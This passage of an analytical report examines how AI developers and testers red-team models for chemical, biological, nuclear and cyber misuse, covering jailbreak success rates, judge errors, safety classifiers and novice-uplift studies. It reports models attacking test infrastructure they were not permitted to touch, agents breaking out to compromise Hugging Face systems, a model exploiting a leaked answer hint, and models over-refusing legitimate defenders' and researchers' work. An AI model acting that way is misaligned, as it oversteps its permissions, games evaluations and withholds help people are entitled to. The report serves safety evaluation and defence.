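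OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models in the multi-turn test and presents the results as a curve across budgets. Unlike a single number, a curve shows whether resistance holds steady or keeps falling as the attacker makes more attempts, but it cannot show what happens beyond the largest budget tested.

### From few successful attacks to low misuse risk

A developer may want to conclude from such tests that the risk of misuse is low. That conclusion depends on four premises:

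1. The attacker in the test is as strong as real adversaries.
2. Its goals include the harms that matter.
3. The judge is right.
4. The tested system is the one that people actually use.

If any of these is false, few attacks may succeed in the test while the real risk remains high.

### The strength of the attacker

Real adversaries may have more time or imagination than an automated attacker, or access to jailbreaks that others have found. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and long conversations than on prompt injection.

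The best reply is that developers give their testers advantages that outsiders lack. Much of OpenAI's internal red teaming of Astra used the model's private reasoning and the internal policies behind its safeguards, which showed testers why an attack had failed. Four outside companies also learned which layer had blocked each attempt. If attackers with this much information rarely succeed, those without it should find it harder.

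There is also direct evidence that automated attackers can outperform people. OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on the scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. Some of this gap is probably because GPT-Red could practice before submitting an attack. Without such practice, GPT-5.5 did about as well as people, and it did much better with practice.

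This reply is fairly strong for prompt injection, where the evidence comes from. It is weaker for jailbreaks, because better information helps an attacker improve an idea but does not guarantee that the attacker will think of the right one.

### The choice of goals

A set of supposedly harmful requests may contain few that are clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests that were meant to violate AI companies' policies. Its creators had reported that jailbreaks worked especially well on the political requests. Of the 10 requests in that category, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, two clearly would not, and seven were borderline. The jailbreak success rate on this set, whether high or low, would therefore be weak evidence of how safe a model is.

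A test can also miss harm that comes from combining requests that each look harmless. OpenAI warns that a user could combine individually permissible steps across different sessions, accounts and products. A test that scores one conversation at a time could mark every step as safe.

OpenAI replies that it chooses goals by starting from the harm. For biological and chemical misuse, it developed three detailed scenarios with different threats and kinds of attacker, and it tests its safeguards against the stages of each. It keeps the scenarios secret because they could help an attacker, but it has shown them to selected outside reviewers. The scenarios are a much better basis for testing than a list of alarming questions, although the public cannot check what they leave out.

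OpenAI also worries less about a single dangerous answer, since serious misuse usually takes many steps. Suppose a project needs 10 answers and the attacker has a 50% chance of getting each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 0.1% chance of getting all 10. But if a single jailbreak works on either all 10 or none, the chance of getting all 10 is 50%. The argument therefore depends on how well the model resists universal jailbreaks, and a test needs to measure that directly.

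### The accuracy of the judge

A judge's mistakes affect the measured success rate in a predictable way:

measured rate = share of real failures caught × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how a judge can mislead even when it is equally accurate on two systems. In their example, both systems fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, and one system looks safer.

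Those who rely on low failure rates can reply that false alarms only make a model look worse, so the true rate may be even lower than the measured one. Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case in which a simple keyword check counted 96.0% of one group of attacks as successful, while a model judge counted only 2.7%. Many of the responses contained none of the usual refusal words but still didn't answer the request.

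The formula partly supports this reply. If the measured rate is 0.1% and the judge catches 90% of real failures, the true rate is at most about 0.11%, so ordinary judge errors don't make a low rate misleading. A low rate can be misleading when the judge nearly always misses a certain kind of failure. If it catches only one in 20, the true rate could be as high as 2%, which is 20 times the measured rate. Judges are most likely to miss failures this often where harm is hardest to recognize, such as in specialist technical answers.

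### The tested system and the deployed one

OpenAI ran both of its main jailbreak tests without the safeguards that protect the public product. For ordinary users, there is good reason to consider the results cautious, because the public version adds classifiers and other protections that an attacker must also get past. OpenAI did test the model and its safeguards together in its searches for universal jailbreaks.

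But the deployed system differs between accounts. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky, and it helps vetted cybersecurity professionals with work it refuses to do for others. On one set of tasks that involved demonstrating how a software flaw could be exploited, Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with the access OpenAI gives to approved defenders. The difference is intentional, since defenders need this help.

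A low failure rate for the public version therefore does not apply to someone who has stolen an approved defender's account, a risk OpenAI includes in its threat model. A jailbreak test of the public version does not measure that risk. To measure it, OpenAI would have to test how well it verifies users, protects their accounts and notices changes in their behavior.

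## What the loop can and cannot cover in CBRN misuse

An automated loop can test whether a model refuses to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers and outside testers now publish such results regularly, mostly for biology. Showing that an answer would have worked or made someone more dangerous is much harder, because the loop's judge usually lacks the necessary knowledge and evidence.

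### Published results from automated tests

OpenAI's static jailbreak test, in which attacker models wrote prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, has two biology categories. The models refused these shares of the prompts:

| Model | Biology, high risk | Biology, severe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% | 73.0% |

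GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper models that OpenAI released later in September 2026, and an attacker can choose either over Astra. GPT-6 Sol failed on 14% to 19% of the biology prompts, compared with 2% to 3% for Astra, yet it scored 50.6% on a virology exam where Astra scored 55.8%. An attacker who switches to Sol may therefore lose little expertise and meet weaker refusals. The production classifiers, which this test leaves out, have to compensate for those weaker refusals.

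OpenAI also runs a biology refusal test with a mixture of synthetic, red-team and real prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol got a safety score of 0.943 out of 1 on the test's severe requests, but refused only 10.3% of the severe jailbreak prompts. The results differ so much because the jailbreak test consists entirely of attacks designed to beat similar models. Astra scored 0.998 on the severe requests. It scored 0.978 for answering benign requests, slightly below its predecessor's 0.989.

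SecureBio found a similar trade-off with BioTIER, its safeguard test. Astra refused about 17 percentage points more of the harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed about 4 points fewer of the benign ones. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, models' scores change from day to day, which is evidence that developers keep adjusting their safeguards. A published score may therefore be for a version of the product that is no longer in use.

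Gray Swan has newer results and tests chemical misuse separately. It attacks each model with jailbreaks of one or more messages and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. It keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, and it uses its public competitions as a source of attacks. The results for three models from November 2026 were:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
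|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low for attacks that people developed to break models, but they apply to one attempt, and a persistent attacker would make many. Account bans may stop the attacker early, but this test does not measure their effect.

The research group FAR.AI uses a measure that takes persistence into account. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A cost is easier than a success rate to compare with an attacker's resources, though it will fall whenever someone finds a cheaper attack.

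### A bioweapons figure that covers other harms

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* relayed a Wall Street Journal report on tests by the networking company Cisco. The article gave attack success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models, and its headline implied that these rates were for questions about biological weapons.

The figures are almost certainly not specific to CBRN, because they match the overall range in Cisco's May report. That report, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), tested 15 models from five companies with 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and success rates ranged from 7.89% to 88.30% with all harms combined. The harms it discusses include hate speech, murder and bomb threats, but no CBRN category.

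Even a biology category would have supported only weak conclusions about each model, since the typical category had about five attacks per model. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the filters that finished products include. The models tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, are now several releases old.

The Next Web reports that Cisco's researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. This shows the safeguards failed at least once on each, but not how often they fail or whether the information was useful.

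### Biology as a stand-in for the other three

Most of these tests cover only part of what CBRN stands for:

| Test | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's jailbreak and refusal tests | Yes | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| SecureBio's BioTIER | Yes | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Gray Swan's misuse tests | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Yes | Yes | Not named | Not named |

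OpenAI's monitoring covers chemistry as well as biology, but the company uses biology tests to decide how to classify a model's capabilities in both, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. That is a sensible way to set priorities, but it does not show that safeguards work equally well in both areas. In Gray Swan's results, GPT-6.2 Astra was about twice as likely to fail on a biological attempt as on a chemical one.

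*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) is an exception. It tested 10 commercial models on 200 prompts covering all four areas, plus 180 from an existing set. Attack success ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for a small model from Mistral. The range shows how much safeguards differed between companies at the time, but developers have since replaced most of those models. Radiological risk in particular has almost no current public results.

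### Judging an answer takes a specialist

A general-purpose judge is likely to flag answers about biology that sound dangerous but are wrong, and to miss answers that look like routine science but would greatly help someone planning misuse.

SecureBio's work on Astra includes an example of the first problem. On one sensitive biology test, a version of Astra that does not refuse gave the first answer SecureBio had seen get full credit on both scoring criteria. SecureBio's experts reviewed the answer and had doubts about its efficiency and reliability, and OpenAI describes its practical feasibility as uncertain. In a training loop, that answer would have counted as a full success for the attacker.

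*Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the software company LatchBio, tests the second problem with 46 fictional tasks that resemble real research but conceal a hazard, and 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published studies. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards and from 7% to 74% on the legitimate work. With ranges this similar, a high refusal rate is weak evidence that a model can recognize a hazard. Wrongful refusals also do harm. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

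A single virologist may also be unable to tell whether Astra's answer is right. The virology exam requires a test taker to pick out every true statement about a laboratory problem and no false ones. On this exam, 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%, while Astra scored 55.8%.

Experts also disagree about what a correct answer would mean. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* quotes Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who called some AI-generated attack concepts "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, said experienced actors often face their major problem at a later stage than the one people worry about. Both could be right, because an answer can be realistic on paper and still leave the hardest work undone.

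### Rubrics that experts write

Developers can have specialists write a rubric once and let a model apply it thousands of times. This saves most of the specialists' time while still using their knowledge.

One of OpenAI's capability tests took a lot of work by human experts to build. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves. For each procedure they wrote three questions about realistic mistakes, 156 in all, which other experts reviewed. Twelve more experts then took the test to provide a baseline. The procedures are not available online, so a model cannot have memorized the answers.

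The approach works well for questions with a known answer, such as what went wrong in an experiment. It works less well for open-ended requests, because a rubric covers only what its author thought to include. The answer that SecureBio's experts doubted had received full credit for meeting both criteria, so it still took people to notice the problem.

Rubrics and questions also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests of practical laboratory knowledge because they may no longer distinguish between strong models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the publicly described biology benchmarks had all rapidly saturated, meaning that models score near the top. Experts therefore have to write new questions and rubrics for the loop each time the old ones become too easy.

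Even with good rubrics, testers would have to agree on what a model needs to achieve. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work or to compare them across models.

### Nobody can safely try out the result

No responsible tester can follow an answer about a biological weapon to see whether it works, whereas a security tester can run an exploit on an isolated computer.

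OpenAI's account of its automated red teaming, which covered both cyber and biological safeguards, illustrates this difference. For known cyber jailbreaks, the company checked whether the model went on to produce working exploits. It reports no comparable outcome for biology, where the closest evidence is whether the model gave an answer it should have withheld.

Developers get around part of the problem with harmless stand-in tasks. Scientists have already done a safe experiment and have not published the results. The model predicts those results, and a program compares its predictions with what happened in the laboratory. OpenAI used four such tasks to see whether Astra might help an expert develop a new biological threat:

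| What the model predicts | Astra's best score | Level that would cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How virus proteins interact with animal cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 |

Astra did not reach the level of concern on any of these tasks, even when OpenAI included scores from a version that does not refuse. The results come from real measurements, which is an advantage over a model judge's opinion. But OpenAI says the levels are hard to set for most of these tasks, and for three of them it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The tasks are also easier to define than the dangerous work they represent, since predicting a measurement is different from designing something new.

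OpenAI found flaws in two older stand-in tests only after using them. In one, a variable name revealed how many of the choices were correct, and some early versions of the model detected this. In the other, a separate AI model did the scoring, and OpenAI expected that it would become hard to tell whether a high score meant better biology or just reproducing the scoring model's mistakes. OpenAI is replacing both with tests that depend more on laboratory data.

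Stand-ins have another problem that better data cannot solve. The model is supposed to help with them, and a jailbreak test needs requests that the model should refuse. Stand-ins can therefore help a developer decide how strong its safeguards need to be, but they cannot show whether those safeguards work.

### Classified knowledge and the nuclear classifier

Governments keep much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons secret, so a company cannot get a complete rubric by hiring a few physicists. A private developer may not know which answers are dangerous, and officials who do know may not be free to tell it. Biology is more open. RAND (2024) studied AI and biological attacks without using classified information or requiring researchers to have security clearances.

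Anthropic's solution was to work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff red teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year. Then, as Anthropic describes it, the two organizations built a classifier in stages:

1. NNSA wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.
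2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

This arrangement resembles an automated loop in which government experts check the judge, and it let the government keep its secrets and Anthropic keep its users' conversations private. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the test used more than 300 synthetic prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

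There were no false alarms, so every mistake was a missed worrying prompt. The misses were 5.2% of the worrying prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so worrying prompts made up about 73% of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2). Only about 80 of the roughly 300 prompts were therefore harmless. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 80 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%.

Even a rate that low would matter, because most conversations about nuclear topics are harmless and false alarms could easily outnumber real cases. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that companies can have difficulty telling a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to build a bomb.

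The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of Claude's traffic. News from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic red teamers. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the red teamers did not know the classifier was running and so had not written their prompts with it in mind. However, Anthropic does not say how many prompts there were.

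The partnership shows that a developer can build a useful defense without seeing the underlying secrets. Anthropic still depends on NNSA to tell it what the list of indicators leaves out. Anthropic offered to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, but companies without a government partner would find it hard to check their own version.

### Constitutional Classifiers

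Anthropic has used synthetic data on a larger scale for other CBRN risks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method. People write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content that the system should allow or block. A language model uses the list to write many examples of both, and the developer trains two classifiers on these examples, one to check users' requests and the other to check the model's replies. When a new threat emerges, the developer can add it to the list and generate new examples.

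Sharma and colleagues tested the system on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack success without the classifiers | 86% |
| Attack success with the classifiers | 4.4% |
| Increase in refusals of real users' requests | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing needed to run the model | 23.7% |

A successor that Anthropic published in January 2026 needs much less computing and refuses about 0.05% of real traffic.

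This is some of the strongest public evidence that automation can help with CBRN misuse. The classifiers blocked about 95% of the attacks that had worked before, while refusing few additional requests. Writing the list also takes much less expert time than reading thousands of answers.

However, models wrote both the training examples and the test prompts, so both may lack the same kinds of attack. People later found ways past the system in a public challenge. The classifiers also depend on the list, just as the nuclear classifier depends on NNSA's indicators. A hazard that nobody thought to include produces no training examples and no failures in the automated test.

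### When the attacker refuses

The attacker model can limit what a loop covers. Most capable models have safety training, so the attacker may treat a request to write a CBRN test as harmful and refuse.

The security company Dreadnode built an agent that plans and runs attacks from a person's plain-language instructions. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of the agent's developers, said that the model behind it sometimes refused legitimate red-teaming work. Models with strong safety training declined to write tests in sensitive areas, including CBRN. Dreadnode therefore used Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as both attacker and judge.

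The agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, and 85% succeeded. Its full CBRN tests were unfinished when Help Net Security spoke to Dheekonda. The choice of Kimi also shows that, because some models refuse to act as attackers, testers may have to choose one that complies with requests even if another is stronger in the subject. A model that acts as both attacker and judge may be unable to detect its own mistakes about chemistry.

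Attacker models do not always refuse, though. *ClearHarm*, a set of requests that a model should never fulfill, covers biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, categories chosen from suggestions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Proposing what a model should refuse is a milder task than attacking one, so this does not show that Claude would have agreed to the rest of the work.

Model refusals are a smaller obstacle for the leading developers. They can train their own attackers, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, and they have internal versions of their models that do not refuse. Outside testers usually have neither, so refusals are mainly a barrier to independent testing.

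An attacker model that cooperates creates a different problem, because a successful loop collects dangerous answers. Dreadnode published some of Llama Scout's sensitive outputs, including chemical ones, and Help Net Security reports that Dreadnode had not told Meta first. More careful developers keep such material secret. OpenAI withholds its biological threat scenarios, and Epoch AI notes that the methods and results of many biology evaluations are opaque, perhaps partly to avoid spreading hazardous information. This secrecy protects the public, but outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust.

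### Harm that builds up over time

A loop scores replies or conversations, but it doesn't measure uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm. OpenAI expects that someone trying to cause severe harm would need repeated help with their specific problems over many steps.

Testing longer conversations helps with part of this. In Cisco's tests across all harms, GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of single prompts but on 24.68% of attacks in longer conversations. Conley and Chang also found models that failed less often in longer conversations, so a developer cannot estimate one rate from the other. But even a long conversation is much shorter than a project that lasts for months, possibly across several accounts.

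Real cases seem to come to light over these longer periods. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. Scientists have ordinary reasons to ask about biology, so many of their individual questions would probably have looked legitimate. The Next Web describes hundreds of users who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in 2025. Experts who read some of the conversations considered them "dangerously accurate", and OpenAI banned the accounts. A loop that restarts with each conversation cannot test how well a company notices patterns across conversations.

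An attacker model is also a poor substitute for a novice, because it may know far more biology and never has to carry out the instructions. To measure uplift, researchers need to give some people access to a model, give similar people only their usual resources, and compare the results. The Frontier Model Forum describes such controlled studies as a common way to measure how AI affects what people can do.

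### Controlled studies of novices

In the first such studies, RAND and OpenAI each tested whether access to a chatbot helped people plan the misuse of biology. According to Walsh (2024), both concluded that it gave them no advantage, though Walsh cautioned that the findings were not conclusive. The models tested were also much weaker than today's.

A later paper from RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, challenged the idea that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is a major barrier to developing biological weapons. It argues that models can put into words much of the tacit knowledge people learn by practice, so safety assessments give too much weight to the lack of it. Its evidence came from conversations with three models from 2024. Such conversations can show that a model gives accurate instructions, but not that a novice could follow them.

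Two studies from February 2026 tested novices directly, and their results seem to conflict. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave people biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI models also beat experts who used only the internet on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

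In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt harmless tasks in a real laboratory over eight weeks. The tasks represented the skills needed for working with viruses. About half the novices could use AI models as well as the internet.

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the main sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
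| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row shows no sign of uplift, but it depends on only about nine people, four in one group and five in the other. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

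The two studies' results most likely differ because AI helps much more with answering questions than with laboratory work. This is not certain, because the participants and models also differed. If this explanation is right, a jailbreak test that counts accurate answers will overstate what a novice could do with them, at least for the models of 2025.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than the novices using them. People did not always get the best answer out of a model, or did not recognize it when they did. This is another reason why uplift cannot be calculated from a model's exam score or an attacker's success rate. But almost 90% of the participants with AI said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards.

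Uplift studies can change how a developer treats a model. OpenAI classified Astra as High in biology as a precaution, based largely on written tests, and says that further laboratory studies may change that conclusion. But these studies are slow. Hong and colleagues' participants worked in the laboratory in the summer of 2025, and the results came out the following February, after developers had released stronger models. A loop, by contrast, can test each new model before its release.

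## What the loop can and cannot cover in cyber misuse

Cyber misuse suits automated testing better than CBRN misuse does because a program can check many of the outcomes. If a model writes code meant to break into a computer, a tester can run it against an isolated copy of that computer and see whether it works. But a working attack is not always misuse, since security professionals need working attacks too. An isolated copy also leaves out much of what protects a real system.

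### Checking an attack by running it

Many cyber tests borrow from capture the flag, a hacking contest in which players prove they have broken into a computer by retrieving a secret text, the flag. ExploitGym, an academic benchmark that OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra, has 869 challenges of this kind. In each one, the model is given a known software flaw and has to turn it into an attack that works on a separate computer. The test generates the flag as it runs, so the model cannot have memorized it and is very unlikely to guess it.

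A model that never got into the computer will almost never produce the right flag, so checking for the flag produces very few of the false alarms that cause trouble when real failures are rare.

Programs can also measure partial success. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It checks for 16 milestones, from reaching the flawed code to taking full control of the program.

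OpenAI also uses ExploitBench to rate jailbreaks. A jailbreak can get a model to cooperate but make it worse at the task, in which case the attacker gains less than the transcript suggests. When outside companies tested Astra's safeguards, the rating covered both how much forbidden behavior a jailbreak unlocked and how much it reduced the model's ability.

### What a successful run leaves out

A working attack does not show how the model produced it. In one ExploitBench task, Astra could not build an attack from the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI cites this as an example of why Astra's perfect score on the benchmark may be inflated. OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two previously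 unreported flaws during that test.

ExploitGym adds a second judge, an AI agent that checks whether the attack used the intended flaw. OpenAI made a similar change to another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, after finding that the original grading program could not accurately trace an attack to its cause. In both cases a program still decides whether the attack worked, but a model helps decide whether it counts, which brings back some of the errors that make model judges unreliable elsewhere.

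A model can also attack the test itself. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second flag as a decoy in the surrounding test system, which the model had no permission to attack. With its production safeguards off and at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem 1.3% of the time.

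OpenAI built the decoys after a 2026 incident in which agents running ExploitGym compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen network isolation and monitoring. Running attacks to check them is safe only if the isolation holds, which becomes harder to guarantee as models get better at breaking out.

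The copy may also be easier to attack than the original. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, without giving it any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours, so the conclusion held up, but a fully automated loop would have recorded the first success as a break-in to the real browser.

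### Defenders and criminals ask for the same things

Suppose an editor at the newspaper needs to check tomorrow's crossword before it is printed and asks the chatbot for the solution. The program finds the solution in the reply and records a leak, although the chatbot did what the newspaper would want.

Throughout cybersecurity, the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, give the example of a port scanner, a tool that finds open entrances to a network, which a security team wants to close and a criminal wants to use. They write that most people who ask AI models for this kind of help are developers, students and defenders. Running the scanner would show that it works, but not whether a defender or a criminal had asked for it.

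A refusal can therefore be a failure as well. OpenAI handles this partly by giving different accounts different rules. Its Daybreak Blue program gives approved defenders more help, and OpenAI measured how many tasks each model completed with and without it:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating that a flaw can be exploited | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
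| Cyber red teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed all tasks that involved finding, analyzing and patching flaws. The program does not unlock everything, and even with this access Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

Astra's 2.4% is reassuring when the user is a criminal, but a defender with a standard account has lost a tool that would help decide which flaws to fix first. OpenAI released Astra expecting the safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, and had warned that they could interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security.

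A training loop can reward a model for helping legitimate users and refusing malicious ones. But someone has to label each scenario based on facts its author made up, such as who owns the network. The model can learn to respond to those facts when a user states them, but it cannot learn from this training whether the user is telling the truth.

### OpenAI's tests of Astra's cyber safeguards

Astra's cyber safeguards build on those of GPT-5.6. For that model, OpenAI used intensive automated red teaming to find universal jailbreaks, then improved its safeguards' coverage of them. It also added activation classifiers, which check the model's internal calculations for signs of harmful content as it writes. If they find any, the system pauses the reply until a separate check determines whether to block it.

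OpenAI expanded this testing in August 2026. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), early results had left it unable to rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It ran regression tests on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check whether old problems had come back, and found no material regressions. It also attacked Astra with its newest automated attackers. The jailbreaks it found came from searching for new techniques.

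Astra's 91.5% refusal rate, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from the cyber part of OpenAI's static jailbreak test. It measures how often the model alone, without classifiers or account controls, refuses prompts written to defeat earlier GPT models. The cyber results for all five models were:

| Model | Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9% to 62.1% |
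| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9% to 64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4% to 94.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4% to 83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8% to 90.5% |

The width of the confidence intervals implies between 350 and 400 prompts, so Astra probably gave unsafe help on about 30. The refusal rate does not show whether any of that help would have worked, even though cyber is the area where a tester could often test this.

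Cyber was GPT-5.6 Sol's best category and Astra's worst. Astra still improved by more than 32 percentage points on cyber, but it improved more on biology and violence. The cyber prompts may be harder, or a model may be unable to refuse cyber requests as broadly without also refusing defenders. GPT-6 Luna's score fits the second explanation. Luna refused more of the prompts than the more capable GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

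OpenAI has a separate safety test that covers what a model does with tools as well as what it writes. It scores each case from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe and allowed) and averages the scores across eight sources. Three sources are real chats, and the other five are simulated tasks in which the model can act. OpenAI built three of the simulations from real cybersecurity-related activity, which makes them much more realistic than its earlier ones. This setup is closer to how an attacker would use a model, but a model can score well on average and still do poorly on one source.

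The classifiers and monitors seem to have changed less than the model. OpenAI found that its misuse monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5 on difficult cases that experts had checked. The rise from 59% to 91.5% is therefore evidence of better refusals, not of an equal improvement in every layer.

### Scale's 1,849 cyber prompts

Oathout and colleagues work for Scale, which sells this kind of red teaming to AI developers, businesses and governments, and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need it. The results are still useful because they compare models from different developers on the same prompts.

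In September 2026, Scale gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Each prompt was a single message. A language model judged the replies, counting a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack rather than defense and was specific enough to act on.

An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, had the highest violation rate at 44%, or about 810 prompts. All of the closed models from leading developers were below 16%, and the two best were below 1%, or fewer than 19 prompts. Other open-weight models may refuse more prompts than the one with the 44% rate.

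Oathout and colleagues conclude that refusing basic questions achieves little. If a closed model refuses to explain how a port scanner works, a developer loses help and an attacker switches to a more permissive model. This argument is convincing for knowledge that is easy to find, but less so for the most advanced work, because the 44% measures how often a model complied, not how good its help was. If only a closed model can find a new flaw in a well-protected system, an attacker cannot replace it with a weaker model that never refuses.

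The 44% comes from a single verdict on each reply. For judging how serious a finding is, Scale recommends two separate scores:

- **The request.** Graders score what the user asked for before they read the reply. Otherwise, a harmless reply can make the request look innocent, and a dangerous one can make the same request look malicious.
- **The response.** Graders then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. Someone who receives an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who receives working code needs only a target.

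The more harmful the request, the less the model has to provide to fail the test. A working scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Scale also writes four versions of the same topic to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, so a model that refuses all four does not pass.

Separate scores for the request and the reply would suit a training loop well. A single "harmful" score cannot distinguish a dangerous request that got a vague reply from an ordinary request that got a dangerous reply, and the two problems need different fixes. When scoring requests, Scale disregards cover stories, such as a user's claim to be a penetration tester (someone a company hires to attack its own systems), and scores what the user actually asks for. This prevents impostors from being scored more leniently,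 but its weakness is that a real penetration tester who makes the same request gets the same score.

The 1,849 prompts are only a first check by Scale's own standards. Oathout and colleagues advise testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, then having cyber experts judge what it built. The September test instead used single messages and had a model judge the responses.

### Hardening a computer system instead of a model

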